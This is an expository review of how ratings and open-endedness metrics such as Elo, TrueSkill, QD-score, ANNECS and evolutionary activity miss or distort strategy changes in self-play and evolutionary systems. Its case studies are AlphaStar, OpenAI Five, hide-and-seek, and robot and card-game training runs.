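The weights also depend on which other agents are in the list. Hernandez and colleagues applied the same equilibrium to checkpoints from one self-play method. Among the first 92 checkpoints, checkpoint 92 had the largest weight, about 3 per cent. Adding the last eight cut its weight to about 1 per cent, though the checkpoint itself had not changed. Researchers are still developing the approach. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) scores a mixture by its exploitability, the largest advantage an opponent could gain against it.

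### A flat rating in a game of tag

A study of simulated robots gives a clear recent case of a rating and a results table diverging. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026) trained one neural network to control a humanoid robot with 29 motors, with its role as pursuer or evader given as an input. A tag counts when the robots come within half a metre of each other. Falling over or leaving the arena ends the game with a penalty. The network trained against a league of up to 32 frozen opponents, including one that does nothing, and met the harder ones more often. Chasing was far easier than escaping, so the researchers also adjusted how often the network practised each role.

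Each saved checkpoint was rated on 4,096 games, split evenly among all earlier checkpoints, with roles assigned at random. The untrained network's rating was set at zero. The rating rose sharply over about the first 5,000 iterations, then stayed near 1,200 for the rest of the run, which lasted about 40,000 iterations. Anyone watching only that curve would have concluded that learning had stopped early.

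Hogg and colleagues also plotted the win rate of every pursuer checkpoint against every evader checkpoint. The evader improved against earlier pursuers between iterations 12,000 and 16,000, and again between 39,000 and 43,000. The pursuer started winning more often against earlier evaders at about iteration 19,000. The researchers interpret this as the two roles trading advantages. They take the flat curve to mean that later checkpoints are not uniformly stronger than earlier ones, though behaviour may still be changing.

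Averaging could hide these shifts in two ways. Wins against some opponents can cancel losses against others. Roles are also assigned at random, so the rating combines chasing and escaping, and a gain in one can offset a loss in the other. The height of the plateau means little. Trained checkpoints beat the untrained network every time, so the fit stays finite only because the researchers added one imaginary draw for each pair.

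The evidence is limited to one seed, on flat ground, in simulation. Hogg and colleagues describe lunging, dodging and diving but do not say when these movements appeared, so the table shows only a change in who beats whom, and the "new strategy" at iteration 19,000 is an inference from it. Some of the odd movements may also exploit the physics engine. Neither the curve nor the table gave advance notice of the change, since the table could show the pursuer's improvement only after the improved checkpoint existed to play.

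### Two variants that both beat their parent

Some researchers avoid a shifting pool by measuring progress against one fixed opponent. Zou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play*, which studies a Chinese card game where two teams of two play matches of many rounds. They trained two variants from the same parent network. The baseline learned from round and match results, while the other also learned from a separate model's estimate of how much each round had changed the chance of winning the match. Each variant had ten training seeds and eight iterations of 250 matches per seed. The researchers played each evaluation match twice, with the teams swapped the second time.

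Both variants grew stronger against the parent, but when they played each other, the results fluctuated around even. Leads appeared at different iterations for different seeds and mostly did not last. Between the fifth and the eighth iteration, the average advantage of the extra signal changed by −0.0175 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a confidence interval from −0.116 to 0.093. The variants' gains against the parent therefore did not show which of them was better.

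A lead measured against a common opponent can differ from the lead in direct play. When Zou and colleagues retested the second seed over 500 pairs of matches, the variant with the extra signal was 0.182 ahead of the variant without it, judged by their results against the parent, but only 0.074 ahead when the two played each other. Chance could account for part of that difference. The researchers do not claim that GuanDan is cyclic, and two equally good methods with noisy training could produce the same pattern.

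Their study also shows the risk of relying on one run. The best checkpoint from the first seed beat its counterpart in 57 per cent of 2,000 matches, a gap of about 50 Elo points. The team then trained five new pairs, as it had planned in advance, and the extra signal helped in none of them.

### Older disagreements between the curves

Loss is no more reliable than Elo as a measure of playing strength. In *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games*, Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero-style programs on small boards, with eight runs for each setting. In Connect Four on a 5 × 5 board, the ratings computed during training fell along with the loss, so the players were apparently getting weaker as their predictions improved. In 6 × 6 Othello, programs trained on one part of the loss had stagnant losses and rising ratings. The researchers also found that ratings from training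 games differed greatly from those in a tournament among the finished players, and recommended the tournament for final comparisons.

Ratings can also overstate improvement. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained a 9 × 9 Go program to predict the margin of victory. A new network replaced the old one if it won at least 55 per cent of 400 games, and the training curve added up the rating gaps from those same games. This biases the curve upward, because a lucky result both gets a network promoted and raises its rating. A network no stronger than the old one reaches 55 per cent by luck about once in 40 attempts, and each promotion adds at least 35 Elo points.

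The final network was rated 4,720 from promotion matches, but roughly 2,950 against a panel of outside networks from another Go program. The two scales don't share an exact zero, so the difference is not an exact measure of inflation. But the promotion rating also kept climbing late in the run, while matches against the outside networks showed no relevant improvement over the last 400,000 or so self-play games.

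### When the wrong model still predicts well

Elo can still be useful despite these limits, but *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) rejected its formula on all eight sets of results it tested. These included chess, Go, tennis, StarCraft and people's votes between chatbots. For most of the sets, the researchers fitted ratings to a random half of the games and checked whether those ratings improved a separate Elo fit to the other half. If the formula were right, any improvement would be no more than noise, but it was larger. They used similar tests on the remaining sets.

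Yet on six of the eight datasets, Elo and its close relatives predicted the next game better than richer systems that allow for cycles. Tang and colleagues split the prediction error into the error that even the best-fitting ratings would make and the error that comes from having to learn the ratings as the games come in. A richer model reduces the first but increases the second. With 100 players, Elo has 100 numbers to learn, while a table with a separate win rate for each pair has 4,950. The StarCraft players had about 39 games each, and on that dataset the separate win rates predicted little better than chance.

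More games can favour richer models, but only if the results contain patterns that simpler models miss. In the card game Hearthstone, with data on 27 types of deck and over 4,600 games for each, the richer models came out narrowly ahead. On the chatbot votes, all the methods were nearly level, even with about 23,000 comparisons per model.

Unlike a chess website, a training laboratory chooses who plays whom and how often, and these choices can affect the Elo ranking. Tang and colleagues prove that Elo ranks players by their average win rate when opponents are drawn uniformly and the number of games is unlimited. With arbitrary matchmaking, it can get the order wrong even when no cycles exist.

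### What a full table recovers, and its price

The obvious answer to this criticism of Elo is to keep the full table of results between checkpoints. Hernandez and colleagues did this for several kinds of self-play on repeated rock-paper-scissors, saving 100 checkpoints per run. Ideally, each checkpoint would beat all earlier ones and lose to all later ones. Under naive self-play, each checkpoint beat the one just before it, but its results against older ones swung between wins and losses. Training against the full history of past versions came close to the ideal. Each table came from a single run, although the researchers describe the behaviour as typical of many runs.

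If every checkpoint plays every other, the number of games grows roughly with the square of the number of checkpoints. A hundred checkpoints make 4,950 pairs, which takes 148,500 games at the 30 per pair that Hernandez and colleagues played. With 30 games, the measured win rate between two evenly matched players is typically off by about nine percentage points. Cutting that error to 2.5 points takes 400 games per pair, or nearly two million in all. Wang and colleagues played only ten games for each of the 3,321 pairs in a tournament of 82 players, and they considered that repeating such tournaments during training would take a great deal of computation.

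Hogg and colleagues had each checkpoint play 4,096 games in total, divided among all its predecessors. A checkpoint with 40 predecessors then plays about 100 games against each, about 50 in each role, so a change in a single cell is hard to trust, while a change across a whole band of opponents is much more convincing. The table need not require extra games. In their method, the games used to compute the rating already cover every pair, so a team that plots only the rating discards results it already has.

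Skipping matches saves computation but risks missing upsets. Pasqualini and colleagues played 207 of the 448 possible matches between their networks and the outside panel, leaving out pairs whose rough ratings were far apart. This is sensible for estimating strength, but it would miss a weak player whose strategy happens to beat a strong one, which is the result that someone looking for new strategies wants to find.

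Even a complete table of results records only who wins. Two checkpoints that play quite differently but have the same results look identical in it. The table also covers only the strategies that training has produced so far. Balduzzi and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that an agent that appears to be outclassed may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully seen. For example, a table with only rock and paper makes paper look strictly better because it leaves out scissors, which beats paper.

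## Coverage, novelty and other measures of open-endedness

The scores used in searches for variety should capture what a results table misses, because they count kinds of solution or organism. But researchers have to write the rule for telling one kind from another before the run starts.

### A 10-by-10 archive

MAP-Elites stores solutions in the cells of a grid. Researchers usually report coverage, which is the share of filled cells, and a quality-diversity score (QD-score), which *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) defines as the sum of the fitness of every solution in the grid.

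Suppose a grid sorts robots into ten ranges of height and ten of weight, and fitness is speed, scored in points with no upper limit. The search has filled 60 of the 100 cells with robots that average 50 points, so coverage is 60 per cent and the QD-score is 3,000. The table shows coverage and QD-score after each of five possible next events.

| Next event | Coverage | QD-score |
| --- | --- | --- |
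| An ordinary walker scoring 40 fills an empty cell | 61% | 3,040 |
| A robot that a simulator bug flings forward, scoring 40, fills an empty cell | 61% | 3,040 |
| A longer stride lifts one cell from 50 to 70 | 60% | 3,020 |
| The bug lifts one cell from 50 to 70 | 60% | 3,020 |
| The first hopping robot scores 45 in a cell whose occupant scores 50 | 60% | 3,000 |

The bug fills or improves a cell just as an ordinary solution does. The method discards the hopping robot, however, so later mutations can't build on it to make hopping fast.

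The bug can also spread without disturbing the curve. The method picks parents at random from the filled cells, so the first robot to use the bug is one possible parent among 61. Its offspring may carry the bug into neighbouring cells, one at a time, until the grid holds robots of 100 different builds that all use it to move. Coverage would then be 100 per cent, and the ordinary walkers would be gone. The QD-score would jump only if the bug gave a robot an extremely high score. Replacing a robot that scores 50 with one that scores 500 would add 450 points, the same as improving all 60 robots by 7.5 points each, and the two changes could look alike on a curve with widely spaced measurements.

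Coverage also doesn't reliably show how much is left to find. Mouret and Clune point out that some cells may be impossible to fill, for example because physics rules out a robot of that height and weight. Coverage also depends on cell size, and the same 60 robots would cover 15 per cent of a 20-by-20 grid. Adding features soon makes a grid impractical, since ten features with ten ranges each give ten billion cells. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) describes the resulting choice between far too many cells and cells too large to search effectively.

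### Counting solved challenges

Systems that invent their own tasks need a different measure. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains a walker on each. The paper's measure, ANNECS, is the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A new course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against all the walkers the run has produced so far, and if the system eventually solves it.

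The comparison covered five runs of each of two versions of the program. The older version could vary only a few properties of a course, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps, and its count of new courses flattened after about 20,000 iterations. The newer version generated terrain with small evolving neural networks, which can in theory produce any landscape, and its count rose almost in a straight line for 60,000 iterations. The flattening was a useful signal that the older version was running out of new courses.

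The newer program's count also slowed slightly after 30,000 iterations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harder courses taking longer to solve, but a shortage of new courses would slow the count in the same way.

ANNECS counts solved courses, so a walker that discovers a new gait on a course the system has already solved adds nothing to the count. A walker that crosses a new course through a flaw in the physics still adds one. Wang and colleagues describe new skills, such as bracing for a landing after a long fall, but readers cannot tell from the ANNECS curve when the walkers acquired them.

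### Counting what survives

Artificial life researchers, who build evolving systems in software, had to separate useful novelty from random mutation. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) did this by measuring survival, using evolutionary activity statistics that Bedau and Packard had introduced a few years earlier. The researcher chooses which components to track, such as genotypes or families of species, and each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step it exists. Diversity is the number of components present, and mean activity is the sum of their counters divided by diversity.

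A third statistic, new activity, covers components that have just lasted long enough to suggest they are useful. To find that threshold, Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow", a copy of the system with the same number of births and deaths at the same times, but with random choices of which individuals reproduce and die. A component that lasts longer than is usual in the shadow probably owes its survival to selection. They place a system in their most open-ended class if its diversity grows without limit while its new activity stays above zero and its mean activity stays bounded. The fossil record met this test, but Echo, a simulated ecology of trading and fighting agents, did not.

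These numbers barely reflect a new ability when it first appears. Suppose three genotypes have counters of 100, 40 and 10, for a mean of 50. If a fourth appears with a counter of 1, the mean falls to 37.75, whether the new genotype has a remarkable new skill or is useless. Its counter then rises by one per step in either case.

Trivial systems can reach the top class, unbounded activity. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built toy models in which "parasites" were 32-bit strings on a grid of "hosts", and a parasite was fitter the more bits it matched. One version reached the unbounded class only by extrapolation, because its new activity was still below the shadow's when the runs ended, and Maley concedes that its products "would never surprise us". A version in which the hosts also evolved exceeded its shadow without extrapolation. Maley stopped the runs before the grid filled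 up, while diversity could still grow.

Maley also found the opposite error, in which a genotype's counter stays low even though selection favoured it. This happens when hosts and parasites keep adapting to each other, because a new genotype soon replaces each successful one. By contrast, a genotype that never changes keeps adding to its counter. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of evolving patterns in a simulated medium, therefore also uses a version of the measure that credits a component only while its share of the population is growing.

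Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox*, replaced the shadow with a waiting period. They label the organisms alive at one moment, let offspring inherit the labels, and after a fixed number of generations keep only the components that still have descendants. They also reduce each genome to its meaningful sites by disabling one site at a time and keeping those whose loss lowers fitness. Four measures follow:

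- Change is the number of surviving components that were absent from the previous surviving set.
- Novelty is the number that have never survived the waiting period before in the run.
- Complexity is the largest number of meaningful sites in any surviving genome.
- Ecology is the Shannon entropy of the surviving components, which rises with their number and evenness. Four equally common components give 2 bits, while four with shares of 97, 1, 1 and 1 per cent give 0.24.

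Dolson and colleagues tested all four measures on the same artificial system, a population of 20-bit genomes, and found that they did not rise and fall together. Doubling the mutation rate raised change and novelty but lowered complexity. Frequent mutation let new lineages drift for longer than the waiting period, so the extra novelty did not mean that the population was finding better solutions. Penalising organisms for resembling one another raised change and ecology but not novelty, presumably because the population was cycling through genotypes it had already found, which would have looked like progress if only change had been plotted.

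The waiting period also delays the measures. In these tests it lasted 200 generations for a population of 200, so a genotype that appeared in generation 1,000 could not be counted until generation 1,200. It would then add one to novelty regardless of its behaviour.

### An observer who keeps learning

Hughes and colleagues propose a test of novelty and learnability that uses an observer's prediction errors rather than counts. The observer's error in predicting product number *T* after studying the first *t* is ℓ(*t*, *T*). Novelty means that, with *t* fixed, for every product there is a later one with a larger expected error. Learnability means that, with *T* fixed, the expected error falls as *t* grows. For example, an observer who has studied ten checkpoints might predict the twentieth with an error of 3 and the thirtieth with an error of 5. After fifteen checkpoints, the errors might fall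 to 2 and 4.

Plotting this as a curve requires choosing an observer and an error measure. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the error measure without knowledge of the system, since an observer could otherwise ignore the system's products and judge its own inventions instead. Anything the error measure leaves out cannot count as novel. Their example is an observer who knows perfect play in Go and predicts only how often each AlphaZero checkpoint will beat perfect play. This observer finds no checkpoint novel, however much the openings change. A less extreme observer who tracked only win rates would share Elo's limitation.

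"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" defines open-endedness by novelty and learnability, but adds that these "give no guarantee of coverage". Other researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. A self-play run can therefore satisfy the definition through years of observation without producing a behaviour that is easy to describe and decisive in play.

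### Rules written before the run

All these measures depend on a grid, component, test or observer that someone chose in advance. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language-model agents, points out that most definitions require researchers to specify the entities and dimensions beforehand, although nobody can fully anticipate the dimensions along which an open-ended system will produce novelty. As a result, the score doesn't change when a new behaviour differs only along an unlisted dimension, and it keeps rising with trivial variation along a listed one.

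*Harmony Harness* (2026) reports that its own scores can miss real changes and exaggerate superficial ones. The system evolves the programs that turn a language model into an agent. One score labels each change by searching for keywords in the system's account of it, so a retry loop goes unlabelled if the account lacks the word "retry", while an edit to a comment gets a security label if the account discusses security at length. Another score compares overlapping fragments of text, so two wordings of one idea score as very different, and adding a large file counts as a bigger change than rewriting the main loop.

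Instead of choosing descriptors such as height and weight, researchers can let the system learn them. *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022) describes a method called AURORA, which alternates between searching for varied robot behaviour and training an encoder, for instance a neural network, to compress the robots' sensor data into a few numbers that serve as the new descriptors. In *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021), AURORA found varied, high-performing behaviour without hand-coded descriptors. One drawback is that retraining the encoder changes what counts as different, so counts of distinct behaviours from before and after retraining are not comparable.

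Methods that search without fixed features are usually still evaluated on them. *Vector Quantized-Elites* (2025) learns its own descriptors but reports coverage of a hand-coded grid. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) likewise projects its solutions onto the "true" features. This makes the comparison between methods fair, but the published score can leave out a behaviour that the search kept as distinct. Dropping the grid doesn't solve the problem. The Vendi Score, which *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) reports beside coverage, estimates the effective number of distinct behaviours from their pairwise similarity, but that similarity is calculated from the chosen descriptors.

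Enhanced POET describes each course by how all its walkers rank on it, and treats two courses as different if the rankings differ. A walker that keeps one leg raised comes last on flat ground and first among tall stumps, so these two courses count as very different. The method needs no list of terrain features, but it can distinguish courses only by skills in which the existing walkers already differ.

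### Models as judges

Another approach is to use a model trained on human data to measure what is new or interesting. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a simulation by how much its latest image differs from all its earlier ones. Repeatedly setting new targets raised that score by 0.009 ± 0.004. This is a small gain, and the score measures only appearance, so a change of behaviour that left the image much the same would barely affect it.

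Two studies have set harder tests for automated judges of interestingness. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared language models' ratings of mathematics problems with people's and found that the models' ratings partly matched people's but did not reproduce their spread. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) used Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors mark the main results in each file. It measured how often a method ranked a marked theorem above an unmarked one from the same subfield, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

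The height of the tree of results that a proof depends on scored 72.5 per cent. A language model that saw only the statement scored 75.9, a weighted mix of 15 simple features scored 78.3, and the two combined scored 81.3. When the model could also read the proof, it matched the features, and it beat them only on curated lists of famous theorems. Gangloff concludes that the model's advantage is knowing which results people already teach and list. That knowledge would help little with a behaviour nobody has seen before. The language models tested were from 2024, so current ones may do better, and theorems in a library are very different from strategies in a training run.

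*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) objects on principle that what a person would want to learn next need not be what helps an artificial learner improve. For monitoring, human interest is arguably the right standard, since people want to know about changes that matter to them. *TerraLingua* uses a language model in this way, to read the logs and describe what the agents did, without influencing the agents or guiding the search. The model can report things that no one listed beforehand, but only after they have happened.

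Measures of complexity are meant to work without a judge. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) scores how differences between a simulation's local rules of change are organised over shorter and longer periods, and its experiments were designed to distinguish this from visual novelty and from motion alone. The paper claims to capture only one aspect of complexity. The study was also intended to show that its simulations were as rich as those from searches guided by neural networks, but it found no measurable way to compare them. A complexity score would also be poor at detecting a simple exploit, such as the Go strategies that amateurs can learn.

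## Strategy changes in StarCraft, Dota and hide-and-seek training

In 2018 and 2019, DeepMind and OpenAI ran three large training projects and recorded both a summary curve and the underlying behaviour for each. These are still the best-documented large runs of their kind.

Each project's main results come from one to three training runs. AlphaStar's main league ran once, for 44 days, after a shorter league under easier conditions. OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, trained once over ten months, and the team then trained it once more from scratch. The main hide-and-seek curves average three seeds. These runs show what happened and in what order, but they are weak evidence that another run would follow the same order.

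### Forty-four days of StarCraft

AlphaStar's league trained main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters side by side. Main exploiters went back to their starting parameters each time a frozen copy of them was saved, league exploiters did so after about one in four copies, and main agents never did.

Vinyals and colleagues obtained those starting parameters by training the network to imitate human players from the top 22 per cent in 971,000 games. The imitation agent could already build every unit in the game, and agents were penalised during league training for departing from its choices. In a smaller experiment, agents trained without human data reached an Elo rating of 149, against 1,540 for agents that used it fully. An apparently new strategy in the league was therefore often a human one that had been rare or badly played and became common and effective.

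An earlier version of AlphaStar played only Protoss, one of the game's three races, on one map. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019) describes a 14-day league in which the agents' estimated rating rose from about 3,000 to nearly 7,000 on the scale used for human players. Early in the league, the agents favoured "cheesy" rushes, or risky early attacks, with Photon Cannons (gun towers) or Dark Templars (warriors that most units cannot see). Later agents discarded these rushes. Some over-extended their bases with extra workers to build a stronger economy, and others sacrificed two Oracles, a type of aircraft, to disrupt the opponent's workers. DeepMind gives the order of these changes but not the days, so readers cannot match the decline of the rushes to a point on the rating curve.

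Vinyals and colleagues rated each frozen player in the 44-day league against the whole league, on a scale that set the game's built-in Elite bot at zero. The main agents' ratings rose steadily for all three races. The main exploiters' performance fell over the same period, which suggests that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. The team trained 17 other agents to follow particular strategies, such as a cannon rush or early aircraft, and kept them out of the league. The main agents also kept improving against these.

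The time between the league's frozen copies limits how precisely anyone can date a change in strategy. *TStarBot-X* calculates from the published numbers that each main agent added a copy about every 12 hours, or 86 in all.

Vinyals and colleagues also computed the league's Nash equilibrium as training progressed, and most of the weight went to recent players. Player 40 joined the mixture when it was created on day 20 and dropped out five days later, once newer agents completely dominated it. This is good evidence that the newer agents had not forgotten how to beat older ones. It reveals little about how they won, because refining an old opening or inventing a new one would push player 40 out equally well. Nash weights can also jump even when play changes gradually, so a player's disappearance is not evidence of a sudden change in play.

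Elo ratings cannot represent rock-paper-scissors cycles. In the league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 such cycles that involved at least one exploiter, and about 200 that involved only main agents. They counted a cycle only if each player beat the next in at least 70 per cent of games. The ratings therefore describe the main agents' steady progress far better than the exploiters' strategies.

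To see how the agents played, the researchers counted the units that the Protoss agents built. The mix of units changed over the 44 days, and the exploiters moved rapidly between mixes while the main agents did not. The resets probably explain part of this contrast, because an exploiter that goes back to the imitation agent and then specialises will change its army abruptly, whatever the rest of the league is doing.

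In the team's experiments on simpler training methods, agents with similar ratings differed in how well they played against their past versions. One group played only the latest versions of themselves, and another split its games evenly between self-play and hard opponents from the past. Their Elo ratings were 1,519 and 1,540, close to an even match. But an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training, was 46 per cent for pure self-play and 71 per cent for the mixed method. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* article (2019), from October, explains how forgetting how to beat past versions narrows an agent's play. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, so reinforcement learning concentrates on them. The neglected ones then look less effective, and the agent abandons them.

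A rating can also climb without any new strategies. The *TStarBot-X* team tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league for one race on far less hardware. Performance rose consistently, but the variety of strategies in the league stayed very limited over five days of training. To fix this, the researchers trained six more imitation agents, each on human games featuring particular units or strategies, and used them as starting points for some new exploiters. The league then produced varied armies. Anyone who knew the six sets of games could have guessed some of the strategies that would appear, but the rating would not have helped them do so.

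### Ten months of Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy a building in each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which the heroes collect gold, buy items and knock down defensive towers. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2021) describes a training run of OpenAI Five that lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0.

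The team tracked progress with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo, by playing each version against a fixed pool of reference agents. An agent that acts at random scores 0, and a gap of about 8.3 points means an 80 per cent win rate. The rating rose quickly to about 200 early in the run and then climbed more slowly, with a bend roughly three-quarters of the way through the computation.

Berner and colleagues attribute the bend to changes they made around that point, in December 2018, when they gave the agent control of a new action, called buyback, and moved to a new version of the game with a changed map and new items. They rated every version of the agent under the final rules, which put the earlier ones at a disadvantage because they had trained under different rules. The team made more than twenty such major changes during the run, so a new behaviour could come from learning or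 from a newly added option.

#### Strategy collapse

Berner and colleagues had the agent play 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and 20 per cent against past ones. They did this to prevent strategy collapse, in which an agent forgets how to play against a wide variety of opponents because it needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its immediate predecessor.

The choice of past opponent depends on a score *q* for each one, and the chance of choosing an opponent is proportional to *e* raised to the power *q*. Every ten training iterations, the system adds the current agent to the pool with the highest score in it. If the current agent beats a past opponent, that opponent's score falls by

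0.01 / (*N* × *p*)

where *N* is the number of past opponents and *p* is the chance of choosing this one. If the past opponent wins, its score stays the same. An opponent that starts with an average chance of selection loses about half of that chance after 50 defeats, provided the other scores stay put.

These scores give some information that the rating does not. Berner and colleagues take a steep drop in selection chances from newer to older opponents as a sign that the agent has found counter-strategies that defeat its past selves. A shallow drop means that much older versions can still challenge it. Researchers could track the drop during training with almost no extra computation, but it would reflect a counter-strategy only after the agent had started winning with it. The team did not test whether it gave any earlier warning.

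#### Behaviours with rough dates

The best evidence of when Dota strategies appeared comes from an earlier training run, which OpenAI (2018) described five days before the ten-month run began. In the first games, the heroes wandered aimlessly. After several hours, they were collecting gold and fighting along the lanes, the three paths that connect the bases. After several days, they were trying to steal the opponents' bonuses and moving between lanes to gain an advantage. With further training, they became proficient at attacking as a group of five. These timings are too coarse to show whether the changes were sudden or gradual.

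In Dota, creep blocking means standing in front of your own side's computer-controlled soldiers to slow them down. OpenAI first taught it to a one-on-one agent by rewarding it directly. Later, a team member left a two-against-two model training over a holiday to see how much further it would improve, and returned to find that it had unexpectedly learned creep blocking without any such reward.

Berner and colleagues describe the changes in style over the ten-month run only in broad terms, partly from the comments of human players. Early versions sought large group fights and neglected to save resources. They won in under 20 minutes if they got ahead, and often lost after more than 45 minutes if they fell behind. Later versions concentrated resources on their strongest heroes and avoided fights when behind. At some stage, the agents also got into the habit of staying together in one lane, which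 earned them short-term rewards but lost them the resources of the other lanes. To counter this, the team assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving. A later experiment suggested that this may have been unnecessary.

Berner and colleagues also do not say when the agents started attacking Roshan, the game's strongest neutral monster, or how often they succeeded. Weak agents that attack Roshan lose, and by the time they are strong enough to win, they have learned to stay away. The team therefore set Roshan's health at random between zero and its full value in training games, so that agents would sometimes find it easy to kill. On 3 October 2018, according to the list of changes to the system, the agent began receiving information about when Roshan would reappear.

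#### The second run

In mid-2019, the team trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch for about two months under the final rules. By the end of training, it beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98 per cent of games. Rerun also provides the clearest case in these records of a named behaviour changing a rating, in this case by lowering it.

The Divine Rapier is a valuable item that drops when its owner dies, and an enemy can then pick it up. When Rerun's agents began to use it, their average reward and TrueSkill rating both fell. When the researchers repeated the training with the item banned, the rating kept improving. The original run had included the item since 28 November 2018 without this problem. Berner and colleagues suspect that the difference was due to the setting for how much heroes shared their rewards, which was already at its maximum when the item entered the original run, but not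 in Rerun. If they are right, the effect of using the item depended on the order in which the designers had made their changes, and nobody could have learned this from either run's rating curve.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small additional networks that used the agent's memory state to predict later events in the game, such as whether its team would soon destroy an enemy building. They did this for versions of the agent from different points in training and tested the predictions on 1,000 self-play games. Predictions of the team's own attacks were best after about 10,000 versions, while predictions of the enemy's attacks were still improving at the end, after 56,000.

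Over those versions, the rating kept rising, from 210 at version 15,000 to 258 at version 54,000. One kind of foresight had stopped improving while another had not, and the rating covered both. The gains were gradual, however, and the researchers had to decide beforehand which events to predict, so the method can track a known skill but would not have found creep blocking unless someone had thought to look for it.

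### Six stages of hide-and-seek

Of the three projects, hide-and-seek has the clearest sequence of strategy changes. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained agents to play the game in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps (*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). Each team had one to three agents, which could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

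A game lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, and neither team scored during that time. At each later step, the hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. Agents received a penalty for straying too far from the play area, but no reward for touching boxes or ramps.

The table gives the approximate number of games played before each stage began. Most of the numbers come from Baker and colleagues, and the last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

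| Stage | Games (millions) | What changed | Side that reward moved towards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running and chasing | 0 | Seekers chase and hiders crudely run away | Seekers |
| Fort building | 25 | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | Hiders |
| Ramp use | 100 | Seekers move ramps to the forts and jump in | Seekers |
| Ramp defence | 110 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | Hiders |
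| Box surfing | 380 | Seekers ride on top of boxes to the forts | Seekers |
| Surf defence | 458 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Still seekers |

Box surfing exploits the fact that, in the simulation, an agent's movement action applies a force to its body whether or not it is standing on the ground. The seekers cannot move a locked ramp, but they can drag a box next to it, climb the ramp and step onto the box. If a seeker then grabs the box beneath it and moves, the box moves too, and the seeker rides it to the fort and jumps in.

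In the last stage, unlike the earlier ones, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes. Baker and colleagues think this was probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all. A monitor that detected new defences only by a rise in the hiders' reward would have missed this one.

The gaps between stages were about 25, 75, 10, 270 and 78 million games, with no obvious pattern. The hiders probably learned to counter the ramps quickly, in about 10 million games, because they already knew how to move and lock boxes. No new stage began for roughly the next 270 million games, more than twice as long as all the training before that.

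#### Changes in the set-up

The number of games agents need to reach a stage also depends on how the researchers run the training. With the default batch of 64,000 ten-step sequences per update, Baker and colleagues report that the agents took 132.3 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. In describing the stages, they give a figure of about 110 million, so the onset is uncertain by some 20 million games even within one paper.

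Larger batches considerably shortened training time but barely changed the number of games needed to reach ramp defence, as long as each batch had at least 32,000 sequences. With 16,000 or 8,000, the agents never reached ramp defence in the number of games OpenAI allotted. Someone who trained only with small batches might have concluded that hide-and-seek agents never get beyond building forts and using ramps.

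The number of stages also depended on the arena and team sizes. All six appeared when team sizes, walls and objects were random. Without walls, only four appeared. With no walls and one agent per side, there were two, and the hiders carried boxes around as movable shields instead of building forts. During training, an estimator that sees the whole arena helps the system judge how well a game is going. When the researchers took away that full view, agents trained with the same amount of computation never got past using ramps.

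### What each number registered

Reward in a zero-sum game measures how well one side does against the other. If hiders stay out of sight for 60 per cent of the 144 scored steps, they each get 28.8 points and the seekers each get −28.8, whether the hiders ran behind a wall or built a fort. When both sides improve equally, the curve stays flat. The hide-and-seek curve moved when strategies changed because the two sides made their discoveries at different times, but it was impossible to tell from the curve alone whether seekers had learned to use ramps or just to run faster.

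In Dota, an odd improvement also did not show up in the agent's average reward. While investigating a failed change to the network, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made the agent win about 55 per cent of its games against the unaltered version. Its average reward, which also counted things like gold and kills, stayed about the same.

Reward design can also affect how smooth a learning curve looks. OpenAI's one-on-one Dota agent normally earned points for intermediate achievements, and its learning curve was smooth. When the researchers rewarded only winning or losing, training took about ten times as long and the curve partly levelled off in the middle.

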